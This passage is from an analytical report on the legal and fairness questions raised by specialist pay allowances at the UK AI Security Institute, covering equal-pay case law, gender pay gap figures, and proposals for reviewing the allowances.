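The Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned that part of the decision in September 2026. The law firm Weightmans explains that Next could pay warehouse staff more because it had trouble recruiting and keeping them, and did not have to justify leaving shop workers' pay where it was. But Next still lost on night-time premiums, overtime premiums and paid rest breaks, so an employer has to justify each part of the pay package separately.

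Leigh Day, which represents the shop workers, objects that the ruling lets employers justify unequal pay by pointing to the same market conditions that caused it. Leigh Day plans a further appeal, and Next wants permission to challenge the parts it lost, according to City AM's *Next dodges ‘hammer blow’ with equal pay court victory*.

### What DSIT would have to show

DSIT's published pay gap figures do not show how many of AISI's specialists are men, so the numbers for AISI in this example are invented. Suppose AISI had 100 technical staff, 75 of them men, and worked with 100 policy officials, 60 of them women. Only the technical staff receive the allowance, so 65 per cent of the men would get it but only 29 per cent of the women. Women would make up 25 per cent of the technical staff and 60 per cent of the policy officials, a gap of 35 percentage points. The gap at Next was about 30 points,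 and the courts accepted that the pay difference there put women at a disadvantage.

A woman in the policy team would first have to show that her work was equal to a male specialist's. Their jobs are too different to count as similar, but AISI's use of ordinary grades might help her. If DSIT had rated both jobs the same under one job evaluation scheme, she could argue that it had already found them equivalent. Otherwise a tribunal would have to compare the demands of the two jobs, possibly with help from an independent expert. The high market price of a researcher's skills would not in itself make the job more demanding.

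DSIT would then have to explain the allowance. A good defence would include evidence from the time showing that AISI could not fill technical jobs at ordinary salaries, surveys of what other employers paid, and records of candidates who refused offers. Rainey and the Next ruling would both help DSIT, since AISI was a new public service that needed people from private companies.

DSIT would find it harder to defend the size of the allowance than the decision to pay one. Evidence that AISI needed to pay a Level 4 specialist £75,000 would not fully explain a salary of £85,000. Nor could DSIT easily defend the difference in pay by pointing to the policy official's pension, because courts generally compare each term of a contract separately.

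The allowance would be easier to defend for some technical jobs than for others. Few policy officials could claim that their work was equal to that of someone leading research on AI alignment. A woman managing ordinary projects at AISI would have a better claim against a male technical programme manager, whose job did not require him to be a machine learning researcher. DSIT would have to show that his technical fluency was scarce enough to explain the whole allowance.

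The allowance also creates an equal pay risk among the specialists. Two research engineers at Level 5 can have the same base salary but earn £105,000 and £115,000 in total. If they do similar work and the lower-paid one is a woman, AISI could not justify the £10,000 difference with general evidence about the market. It would need a reason specific to the two people, such as experience or performance at interview.

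AISI used to have wider discretion over pay. The Stack described an earlier AISI advert for a safeguard analysis lead with an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, so pay for the same job could have differed by £30,000. In the 1989 Danfoss case, the European Court of Justice ruled that an employer must prove its pay system is not discriminatory if staff cannot tell how the system works and women earn less on average. AISI has not published its detailed criteria for choosing a level, which could make its decisions harder to defend.

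The Cabinet Office has employed AISI's staff since July 2026 and would face the same questions about its own policy officials. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2005 that civil servants could not compare their pay with that of staff in another department, because each department negotiated its own pay.

### DSIT's pay gap and fair pay ratios

A gender pay gap is the difference between men's and women's average pay across an organisation, so it can exist even if men and women in the same job earn the same. DSIT (2025) reported a mean gap of 2.3 per cent in March 2025, up from 0.5 per cent a year earlier, and a median gap of 1.1 per cent, up from zero. The civil service's mean gap was 6.9 per cent, according to the energy department, DESNZ (2025).

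DSIT attributed the increase mainly to a rise in the number of senior men. Its report left out GDS and did not mention AISI's allowance. With the invented split of 75 men and 25 women, and an average allowance of £45,000, the allowance would have added about £3,020 to men's average pay across DSIT but only £940 to women's. That difference is around 3.5 per cent of typical pay, more than the reported gap. The effect on the median is harder to predict, though the culture department, DCMS (2025), says differences in professional allowances can make its own median fluctuate.

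DSIT also publishes fair pay ratios, which compare its highest-paid director with the rest of its staff. The director earned £205,000 to £210,000 in both years.

| Point in the workforce | Total pay, 2025-26 | Ratio, 2025-26 | Ratio, 2024-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | £45,811 | 4.5 to 1 | 4.7 to 1 |
| Median | £61,431 | 3.4 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| Upper quartile | £73,934 | 2.8 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 |

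The ratios leave out employees who earn more than any director, so the fall in the ratios does not necessarily mean that pay became more equal. There were 13 such employees in 2025-26, down from 23, and Irving was presumably one. The highest-paid employee received £312,000, which was 5.1 times the median. The top salary rose by 20 per cent from £259,896 the year before, while the median rose by 3.5 per cent. DSIT does not say who the other highly paid employees were or how many worked at AISI.

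### Objections to premiums and objections to low pay

The civil service unions have mostly campaigned for higher pay for everyone. The FDA supports more flexibility for specialists, but its priority is pay progression below the senior civil service. The Public and Commercial Services Union (PCS), the largest civil service union, went on strike over pay in 2023, as did Prospect, which represents many government scientists and engineers. Some of Prospect's members could benefit from specialist allowances, so it has less reason to oppose them in principle.

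The Senior Salaries Review Body has long pressed for a system that rewards senior officials for developing expertise in one job. Both it and the Institute for Government, which has complained about early promotions, are criticising civil service pay in general, not AISI's allowance.

Ministers and their departments defend high salaries as a small cost for necessary skills. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office slips out delayed data on government’s highest earners* quotes a spokesperson who said in 2023 that jobs paying £150,000 or more were 0.1 per cent of the total and helped to "attract high calibre people".

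Abolishing AISI's allowance would do little for low pay across government. One hundred allowances averaging £45,000 cost £4.5 million a year, which is less than £9 for each of the more than half a million civil servants. But the same money would have given each of the 3,895 staff DSIT had in March 2026 about £1,155, or nearly 2 per cent of median pay. Their DSIT colleagues could therefore reasonably ask whether the allowance was the best use of the pay budget.

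### Testing the main criticisms

Critics of specialist premiums worry that they damage morale, and some resentment is likely. One civil servant, for example, complained online about the pay and equipment of GDS's new recruits. DSIT's staff engagement score fell from 61 to 58 per cent in 2025, when the civil service average was 65 per cent, but this is weak evidence that premiums damaged morale. AISI's specialists were fewer than 3 per cent of DSIT's staff, and the department had just absorbed several other organisations and changed its permanent secretary. Comparing AISI's non-technical staff with similar DSIT staff who rarely met the specialists would provide better evidence.

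The allowance does not appear to be driving generalists out of DSIT in large numbers. The share of staff who left the department fell from 13.6 per cent in 2024-25 to 12.8 per cent in 2025-26, excluding staff from its broadband agency. About half of the 2025-26 leavers moved elsewhere in government. The share who left the civil service was 6.3 per cent, the same as the year before and below the latest civil service average of 7.1 per cent. Departures from AISI's small policy and operations teams could be too few to show up in these figures.

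There is better evidence that managers will relabel jobs to qualify for higher pay. The growth of Grades 6 and 7 suggests that departments already use grading to get round low salaries, and an allowance worth more than £25,000 gives managers an even stronger reason to describe a job as technical. AISI does exclude its head of finance from the allowance, but it pays it to programme managers. An independent check on which jobs qualify would make these decisions more credible.

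Departments can also bid against each other for the same people. A software engineer who moved from a Grade 7 job at GDS to AISI's Level 5 could gain more than £34,000, but the government would not gain an engineer. This is less of a concern for AISI's researchers, many of whom came from universities and companies and have few equivalents elsewhere in government. For engineers, AISI would need to show how many it had recruited from other departments. If most came from outside government, the allowance helped bring in skills the government did not already have.

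### Keeping premiums fair

Time limits, like those on the Pivotal Role Allowance, stop a premium from outlasting the reason for it. Many of AISI's specialists have two-year contracts, so AISI can reconsider their pay when the contracts end. But a specialist who gets a permanent job could keep the allowance indefinitely unless its terms prevent this.

Reviews also matter legally. In Benveniste v University of Southampton (1989), the university had appointed a woman on a low salary because it was short of money. The Court of Appeal ruled that it could not keep paying her less than her male colleagues once its finances had improved. A department that still paid an allowance after a skills shortage had ended could face a similar argument.

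The Home Office reviews its skills allowances every year. DSIT has promised to monitor decisions to pay people above the minimum for their grade, including how many benefit men and how many benefit women. It also planned to seek permission to align the pay scales it inherited from other departments, which would require an equality analysis. AISI's recruits start on the minimum base salary, so a check of base pay alone would miss the allowance, which accounts for most of the difference in their pay.

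AISI could publish what distinguishes a Level 4 engineer from a Level 5, much as the digital and data pay framework does for its roles. This would help both applicants and managers without revealing anyone's salary. AISI could also publish the number of men and women at each level, combining small groups to protect privacy.

Technical career paths reduce the need to turn good specialists into managers. The Ministry of Justice's AI unit has such a path, and AISI has one in principle, but generalists have no equivalent. A policy official who becomes an expert on AI regulation usually needs a promotion to earn much more, and the promotion takes them away from the subject the department needs them to know.
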